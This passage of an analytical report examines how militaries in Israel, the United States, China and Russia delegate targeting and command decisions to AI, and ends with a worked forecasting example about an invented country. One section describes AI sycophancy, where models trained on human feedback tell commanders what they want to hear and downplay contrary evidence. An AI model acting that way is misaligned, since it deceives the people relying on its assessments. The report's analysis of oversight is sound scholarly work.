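According to Abraham, the Israeli military checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and then authorized wide use of its lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. Someone in authority had decided that one error in ten was acceptable. An analyst who then approved a name quickly was following that decision, so this is closer to Kahn and colleagues' organizational errors than to automation bias.

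The cutoff also mattered because lowering it adds names with lower confidence scores than those already on the list. This can increase both the number of strikes and the share of mistakes, even if the software and the analysts' training stay the same.

Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported similar figures in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024). In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. An order on October 7 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 per strike. The military told the newspaper that it had changed its rules but its forces obeyed the law.

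### More targets and less restraint

In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 11-day war of 2021, an AI system produced 100 in a day.

Yahli Shereshevsky, who worked on the Israeli targeting experiments, and Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, argue that such an increase can erode restraint even if every strike is lawful. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage, and commanders apply that test to one attack at a time. Militaries also had a practical limit when targets were scarce and took weeks to develop, because analysts focused on the most important targets and left many lawful ones alone. AI removes much of that practical limit but does not change the legal test.

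Suppose a military strikes 100 lawful targets in a year and each strike is likely to kill two civilians, for a total of about 200. If software finds 10,000 targets that pass the same legal test, the total rises to about 20,000, but a lawyer reviewing any single strike would see no difference. The extra targets are also likely to be less important. Killing another junior militant probably does less to win a war than killing a commander, but the legal test compares the civilian harm expected from each strike only with that strike's own military advantage.

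The effect of AI's longer target lists on civilians depends on how commanders use them. Commanders could pick the targets that endanger fewer civilians, or they could attack everything on the list. A faster campaign might also end the war sooner. A shortage of targets was never a dependable restraint, since militaries without AI have also killed enormous numbers of civilians.

The New York Times reported that under an Israeli order of October 8, 2023, strikes could endanger no more than 500 civilians a day in total. One legal scholar told the newspaper that officers might read such a figure as a quota. The military dropped the limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

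Summers describes another safeguard in British practice, where a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. Even a lawful strike may split an alliance or turn a neighborhood against the troops who have to patrol it. The policy adviser's judgment requires knowledge of the politics and time to think, so a targeting cell is likely to drop it first when the queue of targets grows.

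### Both militaries on the grid

The marks below use the columns of the delegation grid, with a range where the evidence is thin.

| System and period | Decision | Under the rules | In reported practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2024–26 | Sorting images | No clear public rule | Act and report, since nobody reviews most images without a box |
| Maven, 2024–26 | Nominating targets | Advise | Advise to act unless stopped |
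| Maven, Iran, 2026 | Attacking | Advise | Advise |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Firing at missiles | Act unless stopped | Act unless stopped |
| GenAI.mil, 2026 | Proposing options | Advise | Mostly advise |
| Gospel, Gaza, late 2023 | Nominating buildings | Advise | Advise to act unless stopped |
| Lavender, Gaza, late 2023 | Nominating people | Advise | Act unless stopped, if Abraham's sources are right |
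| Israeli air strikes, Gaza, late 2023 | Attacking | Advise | Advise |

The rules for nominating targets are the same in both countries, so any difference is in practice, and that difference is uncertain. A review took 45 seconds in an American exercise and 20 seconds in Gaza, which is a small gap. No American analyst has described the war with Iran in as much detail as Abraham's sources described Gaza.

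### Which features explain the pattern

Operational urgency fits the timing in Israel well. Gospel was in use by 2021, but the very short reviews and higher casualty limits began in the days after October 7. The military's officers, software and habits had hardly changed in that time, but Israelis' view of the threat had changed completely. Urgency explains less about the war with Iran, because the United States struck first and chose the date.

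Initiative within units may explain how the software came into use. The 18th Airborne Corps worked directly with engineers to develop its use of Maven, which not all Army headquarters with the same access did. Israel's military also has a reputation for letting junior officers improvise. But the decisions that mattered most in Gaza, on the acceptable error rate and the number of civilians who could be killed, came from higher up, and junior officers had no authority to make them.

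Both militaries involved lawyers, so the presence of lawyers can't explain a difference between them. It may explain why both still had a person approve every strike. Legal review appears to protect that formal step better than it protects the time available for it.

Aversion to losing soldiers favors bombing from the air and a long list of targets, while aversion to civilian casualties favors a short list. Israel loosened its limits on civilian casualties when its leaders felt most strongly about sparing soldiers. In the Israeli experiments, personnel were especially wary of AI intelligence when many civilians might die. If officers in Gaza shared this wariness, they followed their orders despite it.

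Political direction is easiest to see in the United States, where leaders have pressed the military to adopt AI through orders, contracts and a new command. So far, that direction explains the adoption of AI better than the delegation of decisions to it. The 18th Airborne Corps, for example, had already cut its targeting cell to 20 people before Hegseth took office.

Review logs would distinguish between these explanations better than more interviews would. If urgency caused the short reviews in Israel, review times should have lengthened whenever the fighting slowed, even with the same analysts and software. If the orders caused them, review times should have stayed short until commanders changed the accepted error rate or the casualty limit. Israel's campaign in Lebanon would be a useful comparison because the same military fought a different enemy, perhaps under different limits.

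For the United States, the best comparison is between headquarters that use the same version of Maven. Large differences between them under similar deadlines would suggest that the habits of particular units matter. If they speed up together after an order from Washington, political direction is the better explanation. The update to Directive 3000.09 could provide another test. If the new text loosens the rules and the services still propose no autonomous weapons for approval, something other than the rules was holding them back.

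## Command authority and AI in China and Russia

China's military last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, so it has no recent air campaign to compare with those in Gaza and Iran. Most public evidence about how it might delegate decisions to AI comes from what it asks companies to build and what its officers publish. Russia is at war, but much of the evidence about AI in its command system also comes from military journals.

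Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has integrated AI. Forecasters can still use the delegation grid, but they will find it much easier to mark official positions than actual practice.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keywords and a language model, then reviewed a large share of them by hand.

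Many of the requests were for decision-support systems. For strategic decisions, the PLA wanted software that would gather news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension. In one request, it sought help for commanders planning a response to major events. For tactical decisions, most of the targeting requests were for software to find, identify and track targets, including ships and submarines.

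Nearly all of this belongs in the upper rows of the grid, which cover sorting data, proposing options and nominating targets. The requests are much harder to place in a column, because the same ship-tracking software can serve an admiral who approves every shot or a missile battery that fires automatically.

A more revealing request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One officer spending 15 seconds on each aircraft would need at least 20 minutes to get through them all, so the software would have to make most of the flying decisions. But the request doesn't establish who would approve an attack.

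Probasco and colleagues also write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. If so, China would be a good example of the substitution thesis, with AI standing in for officers whom leaders distrust. But their evidence for this is a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick, and none of the requests they quote describes the software as a remedy for poor commanders. The inference is reasonable, since Chinese leaders have complained about their commanders for years, but a military with excellent officers would also want software that merges radar and satellite data.

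The requests show what the PLA was interested in, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the proposals led to working systems. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection also leaves out classified purchases, so finding no request for software that launches missiles by itself would prove very little. Because the requests are no longer online and the researchers did not cite them individually, others can't easily check the researchers' interpretation.

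A few signs suggest progress beyond requests. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, describes decision-support software that the PLA tested in wargames and gradually moved toward operational use, reportedly including a system called War Skull from the National University of Defense Technology. Chinese defense companies have also displayed command systems at air shows. These displays are better evidence than requests that such systems exist, but the companies are trying to sell their products.

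### Who decides in a Chinese unit

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Political commissars share command with regular officers at every level, from army headquarters to submarines on patrol, according to Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). Party committees vote on decisions, and the commander and the political officer are supposed to accept the vote as final, according to the US Army Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM (2025). Either officer may make an urgent decision alone but must refer it to the committee for review afterwards.

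This exception for urgent decisions resembles the "act and report" column of the grid, with a commander in the machine's place. If AI software finds targets faster than a committee can meet, many more decisions could become urgent, and the commander could make them without the committee. The committee could prevent this by approving the software's rules in advance, which would give it more control over each strike than it has now. It is too early to tell which outcome is more likely.

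Researchers disagree about how much freedom Chinese doctrine gives subordinates. Wirth writes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025) that the doctrine prescribes mission command, but Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the military, has undermined it by centralizing decisions and insisting on strict party discipline. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues found in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future US-China Conflict* (2026) that only some PLA researchers recommend mission command, while the leadership strongly prefers central control. Kania describes a compromise in which senior headquarters keep unified control of strategy and joint operations but expect commanders at the front to use their initiative.

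This disagreement may partly be about different levels of command. For example, a headquarters can decide where an army lands and still let a battalion commander choose how to take a village.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly. In one of their scenarios, senior leaders embrace it but mid-level commanders don't trust their subordinates. Senior commanders then use "skip-echelon command" more often, bypassing intermediate units to give orders directly to those further down. Software that shows a general every battalion on one map would make this easier. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, similarly reads a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University as presenting AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions. Mayer's piece is a short commentary, but it fits the other evidence about what Chinese leaders want.

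Since 2015, Chinese leaders have openly complained about the "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. The PLA has bought software that might replace its officers' judgment, but it has also responded to these complaints by trying to improve that judgment, with more realistic exercises against specialized opposing forces and changes to officer education. Kania thinks outsiders should not dismiss the progress the PLA has made.

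A leader may also doubt officers' loyalty. A program that recommends plans may be enough for a loyal but inexperienced general, but a disloyal general can ignore its advice. The leader would then need software that carries out orders without the general, or at least reports what the general does. Nouwens suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead China's leaders to seek AI command systems as protection against disloyalty. This prediction is not evidence that they have done so.

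### The commander's authority in the PLA's newspaper

*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party runs the armed forces. The political scientist Jaehwan Lim collected more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, then counted the articles asserting that a human commander has final authority over operations that use AI:

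| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI | 967 | 2,513 |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% |

The number of articles asserting the commander's authority more than tripled, mostly because the newspaper covered AI more. If the share of AI articles asserting it had stayed at the 2018 level, the newspaper would have printed about 117 of them in 2025, so the growth in AI coverage accounts for two-thirds of the increase. Articles linking AI to command are a better comparison, because many other AI articles, such as those about warehouse robots, have little reason to mention commanders. Lim reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which by itself would have raised the count from 45 to about 135. The editors have repeated the message consistently for years, but there is little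 sign that they now emphasize it more.

Lim used a computer to search the full text of each article for combinations of Chinese keywords. An article counted if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, in wording such as "the commander decides". No person read and classified the articles individually, so the search would miss an author who made the same point in unusual words, and it might include one who mentioned it only in passing. Lim therefore treats the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue this way.

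These articles usually argue that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. They discuss commanders and battlefields far more than the party, and operational language appears more than 20 times as often as the language of party control. They also allow considerable automation. Some accept that a commander may give a machine limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene, which puts the human on the loop instead of in it. A commander could therefore have final authority, in the newspaper's sense, over a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets.

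*PLA Daily* publishes only authorized material, so it is good evidence of the official position but not of what officers believe. It can also offer clues about leaders' plans. In *State Media Signaled Purges Prior to Zhang Youxia's Demise*, Hope (2026) reviewed the newspaper's coverage from before the fall of China's most senior general and concluded that observers might have anticipated his fall. Hope acknowledges that such clues are easier to find once the outcome is known.

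Other Chinese military writers have gone further than the newspaper and expect AI and human officers to share command and make up for each other's weaknesses, according to Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). Kania found that Chinese writers tended to ask which mix of human and machine would work best, and were less inclined than Western writers to treat human control as an absolute requirement.

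*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 publications with PLA ties. Many of the writers wanted officers to understand AI better. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, for example, argued that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, so its users must know its limits and establish who is accountable. The review mentions using AI to make up for commanders' shortcomings only as a possible future use "worth watching". This was evidently not a main theme in the articles, which is a reason to doubt that the PLA openly thinks of AI this way.

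### AI that agrees with the commander

In June 2026, *PLA Daily* printed a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article called this a "severe threat" and attributed it partly to the human feedback used in training. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer those that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

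Suppose a general favors a landing at dawn and asks an AI model to assess the plan. A sycophantic model might emphasize the advantage of surprise and play down a forecast of fog. The general would then be more confident in the plan without having received an independent assessment of it.

Sycophantic software gives answers that match the user's views, which is the reverse of automation bias, where the user defers to the software. A general who consults such software all day has still delegated almost nothing, so heavy use of AI would again be a misleading sign of delegation. Sycophancy could be especially harmful in a military whose staff officers are already afraid to contradict the general.

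### The purges and the reports AI depends on

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. By August 2026, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection, remained of the commission's seven members. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

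The purges had started well before that. A Pentagon report quoted by Erickson (2025) found that, after two expulsions in July 2024, eight of the 42 military members of the party's Central Committee chosen in 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation.

Observers disagree about the reasons for the January removals. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) summarizes the official explanations, which include corruption, undermining Xi's authority over the military and damaging its ability to fight. Some outside analysts think Xi saw the generals as obstacles to modernization, while others think the generals had become too powerful. Tirk expects the purge to hamper the commission and large joint operations but to have little effect on ordinary fighting units.

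If distrust drives delegation, the pressure to use AI should be greatest at the top of the chain of command. But senior officers' work, such as campaign planning, is harder to automate than recognizing a ship, so Xi may most want to replace human judgment where software is least reliable. Newer models are, however, much better at drafting plans than those of a few years ago.

Lim argues that the purges could also make the software worse. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report only good news, and decision-support systems rely partly on their reports. If ten brigades each reported 90 vehicles ready but had only 60, software used to plan a landing would include 900 vehicles when only 600 were ready. An experienced staff officer might know which brigades exaggerate, but software trained on the same false reports would probably accept the figures.

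Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders worry about false reporting. According to Lim, the Central Military Commission adopted disciplinary rules in late 2025 that barred units from faking their readiness for war or inventing training results. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared in *PLA Daily* six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The newspaper has also printed some 340 articles since 2018 linking AI to topics such as training data and data quality. Lim searched in several ways but found no article that connected fear of the purges with false military reports and then with worse AI. Officers may not have noticed the problem, or they may know that no editor would let them blame it on Xi's campaign. Lim acknowledges that public sources can't settle this.

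False reports would affect some systems more than others. As Lim notes, an officer's inflated readiness report does not change satellite images, so software that finds ships or submarines is much less exposed than software that plans supplies or assesses units. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues describe involve sensor data, which suggests that much of what the PLA is trying to buy would avoid this problem.

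AI might even help leaders catch officers who lie. If sensors on vehicles recorded which engines had started that week, headquarters could compare the records with each brigade's report. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese state media promoted using AI to register and monitor equipment before a military parade in September 2025. Fear could therefore make AI less reliable for some tasks while giving leaders another reason to buy it.

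### Is China replacing its officers' judgment?

The procurement requests and the newspaper seem to conflict. Probasco and colleagues think China's leaders want AI to compensate for weak officers. Lim thinks the military publicly rejects the idea of AI replacing commanders, and therefore that if AI is replacing them, the leadership is imposing this on the military. There are good objections to both readings.

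The requests are a weak test because militaries that trust their officers buy similar software. Few people would attribute the US Army's use of Maven to distrust of its officers. The timing isn't clear evidence of distrust either. By Kania's account, the PLA began debating AI in command in earnest after the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go in 2016. That was soon after the complaints about the "five incapables" began, but many other militaries also became interested in AI at that time. The PLA's interest came before the purges of recent years, so they cannot explain it.

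Lim's reading also has problems. Xi, who would impose AI on the military, also chairs the commission that owns *PLA Daily*, the newspaper that defends the military's commanders. Its articles might reflect a real commitment to those commanders, or they might be meant to reassure officers while the leadership buys software that threatens their standing.

The articles are also mostly about authority, while the substitution thesis is about judgment. Suppose software considers 50 plans and shows a colonel the three it ranks highest. The colonel chooses one and takes responsibility for it, as the newspaper requires. The colonel still has full formal authority, but the software has done much of the judging by rejecting 47 plans. Lim's counts therefore help place the formal mark on the grid but help very little with the effective one.

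Neither source should change a forecast much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China's leaders are using AI to replace officers' judgment. Suppose also that the PLA would be 90 percent likely to publish requests like these if they are, and 80 percent likely if they are not. The requests should then raise the estimate only to about 53 percent. If the newspaper would be 80 percent likely to defend commanders' authority in the first case and 90 percent likely in the second, its articles bring the estimate back to 50 percent.

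Evidence about disagreements between officers and software would be much more useful. If commanders had to justify to the party committee every departure from the software's recommendation, but never had to justify following it, that would be a strong sign that the PLA was replacing their judgment with AI. So would a system that sent orders from headquarters straight to a battery, bypassing the officers in between. Exercises that rewarded commanders for spotting the software's mistakes would instead suggest that the PLA was using AI to support their judgment.

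The evidence so far suggests that China's leaders have reason to welcome AI that helps headquarters direct more units, because they prefer central control and have doubts about their officers. It is still unknown whether they would let that software overrule a commander.

### Russia's automated command systems

Russia also has a tradition of centralized command, but its military writers discuss AI differently. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese military writing from January 2014 to October 2024 and finds that Russian thinking about AI in command grew out of a Soviet idea, the automated command system, known by the Russian abbreviation ASU.

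An ASU helps people plan and manage military operations. The most developed ones apply rules that experts wrote in advance, and they do not learn. Such a system might use the size of a target and the type of gun to calculate how many shells an attack needs. If the enemy began digging deeper trenches, it would keep calculating the same number of shells until someone changed the rule.

Russian theorists expect AI to remove this limitation by learning and adapting. Some argue it could make decisions from incomplete information as the situation changes. They also want a "Unified Information Space" that would give commanders more reliable information closer to real time. But they generally see AI as support for the commander and seldom endorse merging human and machine judgment. The same tradition also includes Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system, which automated part of the decision to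 launch nuclear weapons.

Puranen and Kukkola found these main differences from Chinese writing:

| Subject | Russian writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|
| AI in command | A tool that supports the commander | A partner that forms a "hybrid intelligence" with the commander |
| Military organization | Little discussion of how AI will change it | Smaller, changing groups of people and machines |
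| Autonomous weapons | Robots that choose targets and attack in swarms, after 10 to 15 years of development | People gradually moving to the rear as machines do the fighting |
| Importance of AI | A valuable new capability, and often a threat | A new form of war and a chance to overtake the United States |

Some Chinese predictions are extreme. In a 2021 book, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng imagined a distant future in which AI commands whole formations and decides how they fight. This differs greatly from the position in *PLA Daily*, so forecasters who read only such books would see Chinese attitudes very differently from those who read only the newspaper.

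The choice of texts may also explain part of the contrast between the countries. The Chinese material that Puranen and Kukkola analyzed includes whole books, which leave room for speculation about the distant future, while most of the Russian material came from journals. If the contrast is real, centralized command alone can't explain it, because both countries have it. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may make its writers more optimistic, while Russian writers worry more about nuclear deterrence and keeping their country's status. Those would be differences in strategic culture rather than military organizational culture.

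Russian theory is also an uncertain guide to Russian practice. Before 2022, many Russian theorists wrote that information and psychological pressure might decide future wars with little fighting. The armed forces, meanwhile, kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence. They then invaded Ukraine and ended up fighting a large conventional war.

### Russian drones in Ukraine

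Battlefield autonomy has arrived sooner than the Russian theorists expected, and in a different way. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was Chinese-made, with a processor from the American company Nvidia.

The V2U departs from the theory in two ways. The theorists emphasized large command systems that would connect the whole military, but the V2U is a small, cheap weapon that can work without a connection to headquarters. They also considered technological independence essential to Russia's position as a great power, but the drone depended on foreign parts, evidently because the army needed working drones too soon to wait for a domestic chip.

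The report comes from an enemy intelligence agency, which might exaggerate the threat to win support. Examining a captured drone can also show what its software can do without showing how its operators used it. They may have sent it only to places where almost every vehicle was Ukrainian, which would limit the decisions they delegated to it, or let it search for targets over a wide area that included civilian traffic.

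Puranen and Kukkola wrote in 2025 that AI was still "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" of the war. That may be a fair description of AI in command, but it was becoming outdated for drones, since both sides were using software to find or follow targets after jamming had cut the pilot's link.

Russian forces also counter jamming without delegating decisions to AI. Some of their drones trail a long fiber-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio. The pilot can steer until impact, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Because autonomy is only one way to counter jamming, more jamming does not always lead to more delegation.

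Russia and Ukraine have both turned to onboard guidance, which seems to support the view that need outweighs culture. But both armies also inherited the same Soviet habits of command, so this can't show whether need or culture mattered more. A comparison with an army that had faced the same jamming but had no Soviet past would be more informative.

### Marks for China and Russia

The grid for China and Russia has more gaps than the one for the United States and Israel. Its middle column combines official statements with professional writing, which is a weaker guide than binding rules.

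| Military and decision | In official or professional writing | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| China, proposing options | Advise | Unknown, with signs of testing |
| China, nominating targets | Advise | Unknown, with many requests for software |
| China, attacking | Advise to act unless stopped | Unknown |
| Russia, proposing options | Advise | Unknown |
| Russia, attacking with drones in Ukraine | Full autonomy expected in time | Advise for piloted drones, possibly act and report for the V2U |

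Where evidence is missing, inferring from China's centralized military culture that the PLA must tightly restrict its software would be circular, because it assumes the link between culture and delegation that is under study. It is more useful to record the answer as unknown, since a PLA exercise in which headquarters loses contact with its units could provide evidence. Observers could then see whether the officers on the spot took over, the software did, or everyone waited for the link to be restored.

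## Making a forecast: a worked example

A forecaster will rarely have a complete delegation grid for any military, but can still put a probability on one specific decision. This example uses an invented country, Marland, and all the numbers about it are illustrative.

Marland is at war with a neighbor that jams its drones. Its officers answer personally for every strike they order. Its president has purged the generals and moved most decisions up to headquarters, which also writes the rules for the army's software. At the end of 2026, a forecaster considers whether it will be credibly confirmed by the end of 2030 that Marland uses a system that attacks crewed targets without a human approving each attack.

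### Writing a question that can be settled

Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer. An anti-tank mine, for example, attacks crewed vehicles without anyone's approval, and armies have used such mines for about a century. The forecaster should decide these cases in advance:

| Term | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| System | A weapon that chooses its target after launch | A mine, or a missile that follows a target a person chose |
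| Crewed target | A tank, ship or aircraft with people aboard | A missile or drone, or an airliner that a missile defense mistakes for a missile |
| Without human approval | A person sets the area and the target types, and the weapon chooses the truck | A pilot chooses the truck and software steers the last kilometer |
| Uses | At least one attack in combat | A test, an exercise or a parade |

An attack also counts if an operator could have aborted it but nobody approved it. It doesn't count if a pilot approved the target, even after only a glance. This rule makes the question easier to settle, but it leaves out much of effective delegation, so a "no" would not prove that people in Marland check what their software recommends.

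"Credibly confirmed" could mean that two organizations have publicly concluded that Marland made such an attack, each using evidence it gathered itself. At least one must be neutral in the war, and at least one must have examined the weapon or its recorded data. Marland's own admission can replace one of these conclusions, but because governments sometimes boast, it isn't enough alone.

Russia's V2U attack drone shows how strict this definition is. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted V2Us and found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. That is strong physical evidence, but it comes from Russia's enemy, and Bondar's account is not a separate examination. The V2U would therefore fail the test until a neutral party gathered its own evidence. The drone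 may well attack without approval anyway, so the forecaster is estimating the chance that such attacks are confirmed, which is lower than the chance that they happen.

### Choosing a starting probability

The reference class should resemble the decision in question. Radar is a poor match because people still chose the targets. Automated air defenses are closer, but they mostly fire at missiles. Drones with onboard guidance are closest, though they have only a few years of history.

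Suppose the forecaster combines the closer cases into a list of 20 militaries that had a weapon with an automatic mode. The list includes militaries that never switched the mode on, since histories tend to leave them out. Within four years, six of the 20 had carried out confirmed attacks on crewed targets without human approval, which gives a starting probability of 30 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15 to 50 percent.

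The next step is to convert the probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43. Odds are easier to adjust than percentages, because doubling a probability of 60 percent would give an impossible 120 percent.

### Adjusting for Marland's features

Each feature multiplies the odds by how much more common it is among militaries that made such attacks than among those that didn't. If 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second were at war, being at war doubles the odds.

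| Feature | Multiply odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Active war | 2 | 0.86 | 46% |
| Strong personal accountability | 0.7 | 0.60 | 38% |
| Distrust of officers, under the substitution thesis | 1.5 | 0.90 | 47% |

War gets the largest multiplier because jamming gives Marland a practical reason to let drones choose targets, and because Marland's enemy will collect the wreckage. Accountability lowers the odds because it gives officers a reason to insist on approving each strike, and the question is only whether approval took place.

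Distrust of officers is the hardest feature to use because experts disagree about whether it increases or reduces delegation. Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, hypothesized that authoritarian regimes that distrust people will "naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions" (Washington Times, 2015). His evidence was a Soviet plan for a fully automated system to find and strike targets, which is better evidence of what planners wanted than of what commanders would have switched on. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* reports the opposite expectation about China, that a military with centralized command and mistrust of subordinates may resist autonomous systems.

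If the second view is right, distrust should lower the odds. Multiplying by 0.67 instead of 1.5 gives odds of 0.40, or a probability of about 29 percent. One disputed assumption about culture therefore moves the forecast by 18 percentage points.

A forecaster who finds the two views equally plausible can average 47 and 29 to get 38 percent. This was also the forecast before considering distrust, so distrust doesn't change the forecast when it seems equally likely to raise or lower it. Marland's headquarters writes the software's rules, which is a modest reason to favor the substitution thesis here.

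### Counting the same evidence twice

Marland's president has both purged generals and centralized command. A forecaster might treat these as two independent signs of distrust and multiply by 1.5 for each. The odds would rise from 0.90 to 1.35, and the probability from 47 to about 57 percent.

This is a mistake if both actions come from the same distrust. Someone who already knows about the purges will hardly be surprised that the president also keeps decisions at headquarters, so the centralization adds little evidence. It may still add some, because leaders also centralize for other reasons, such as scarce aircraft. If the forecaster gives it a multiplier of 1.1 after accounting for the purges, the probability rises only to about 50 percent.

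War is just as easy to count twice. Jamming, a shortage of soldiers and pressure for quick results are all reasons why war doubles the odds, so they shouldn't each get a multiplier as well. If all 20 militaries in the reference class had been at war, the starting 30 percent would already include the effect of war, and the forecaster should not double the odds for it.

### Testing the result

A simple test is to change the least certain inputs and see how far the answer moves:

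| Starting probability | Distrust raises the odds | Distrust lowers the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 19% |
| 30% | 47% | 29% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

All of these inputs are defensible, yet the results range from 19 to 58 percent. The forecaster can still report 47 percent as the result under the substitution thesis, but should publish the range too.

The forecaster can also check the estimate by calculating it another way. The probability of confirmation equals the chance that Marland makes such an attack multiplied by the chance that someone then confirms it in time. If those chances are 70 percent and 67 percent, the result is again 47 percent. But if the forecaster believes that only one such attack in three would meet the standard of proof, 47 percent is too high, because the probability would be only 33 percent even if Marland were certain to make such an attack.

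The forecast should also fall as time passes without confirmation. If the chance is the same in each of the four years and nothing has happened by the end of 2028, the forecast should drop from 47 percent to about 27 percent for the remaining two years.

### Scoring the forecast

After 2030 the forecaster can calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

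| Forecast | Score if confirmed | Score if not |
|---|---|---|
| 47%, under the substitution thesis | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 29%, under the opposite reading | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 57%, with double counting | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 46%, adjusted for war only | 0.29 | 0.21 |

If confirmation comes, the forecast with the double-counting mistake gets the best score, so one result isn't enough to tell which method was sound. Over many questions, events that the forecaster gave about a 47 percent chance should happen about 47 percent of the time.

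The forecast adjusted only for war leaves out both cultural features, accountability and distrust. It is almost identical to the 47 percent forecast because the two features nearly cancel each other out. To test whether including culture improves forecasts, a forecaster should record both versions for every military and compare their average scores after a few dozen questions. If the version with culture does no better, the forecaster should leave culture out.

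### Russia's 30 percent

A forecast is much harder to score when nobody defined the question in advance, as with the often repeated claim that 30 percent of Russia's forces would be unmanned by 2025. In 2014 Russia's defense ministry adopted a program to robotize 30 percent of its "combat power" by 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022). But a November 2014 headline from the Russian news outlet RBC referred to robots' share of the military's armaments, which is a different measure.

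The claim kept changing as people repeated it. Defense Update, a military news site, wrote that remotely controlled platforms would count toward the 30 percent. The Washington Times wrote in 2015 that the goal covered military hardware. The Congressional Research Service wrote of "military equipment" and linked the goal to a modernization agenda from 2008, six years before the robotics program. By 2023 the ministry's goal had become a forecast. A Chinese observer cited by Puranen and Kukkola estimated that 30 percent of Russia's forces would be unmanned in 2025.

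A Russian expert also cited the number, writing in 2016 that the American military expected robots to make up 30 percent of its combat vehicles by 2030 (quoted in Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021, *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*).

The original document is classified, so readers can't consult it to resolve the confusion. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, said in a discussion published by the think tank CNAS (2020) that he suspected the ministry had also changed it after Russia's experience in Syria.

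It is also unclear what counts as a robot. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) cites Russian authors who note that people use the word for anything from a radio-controlled toy car to a smart missile.

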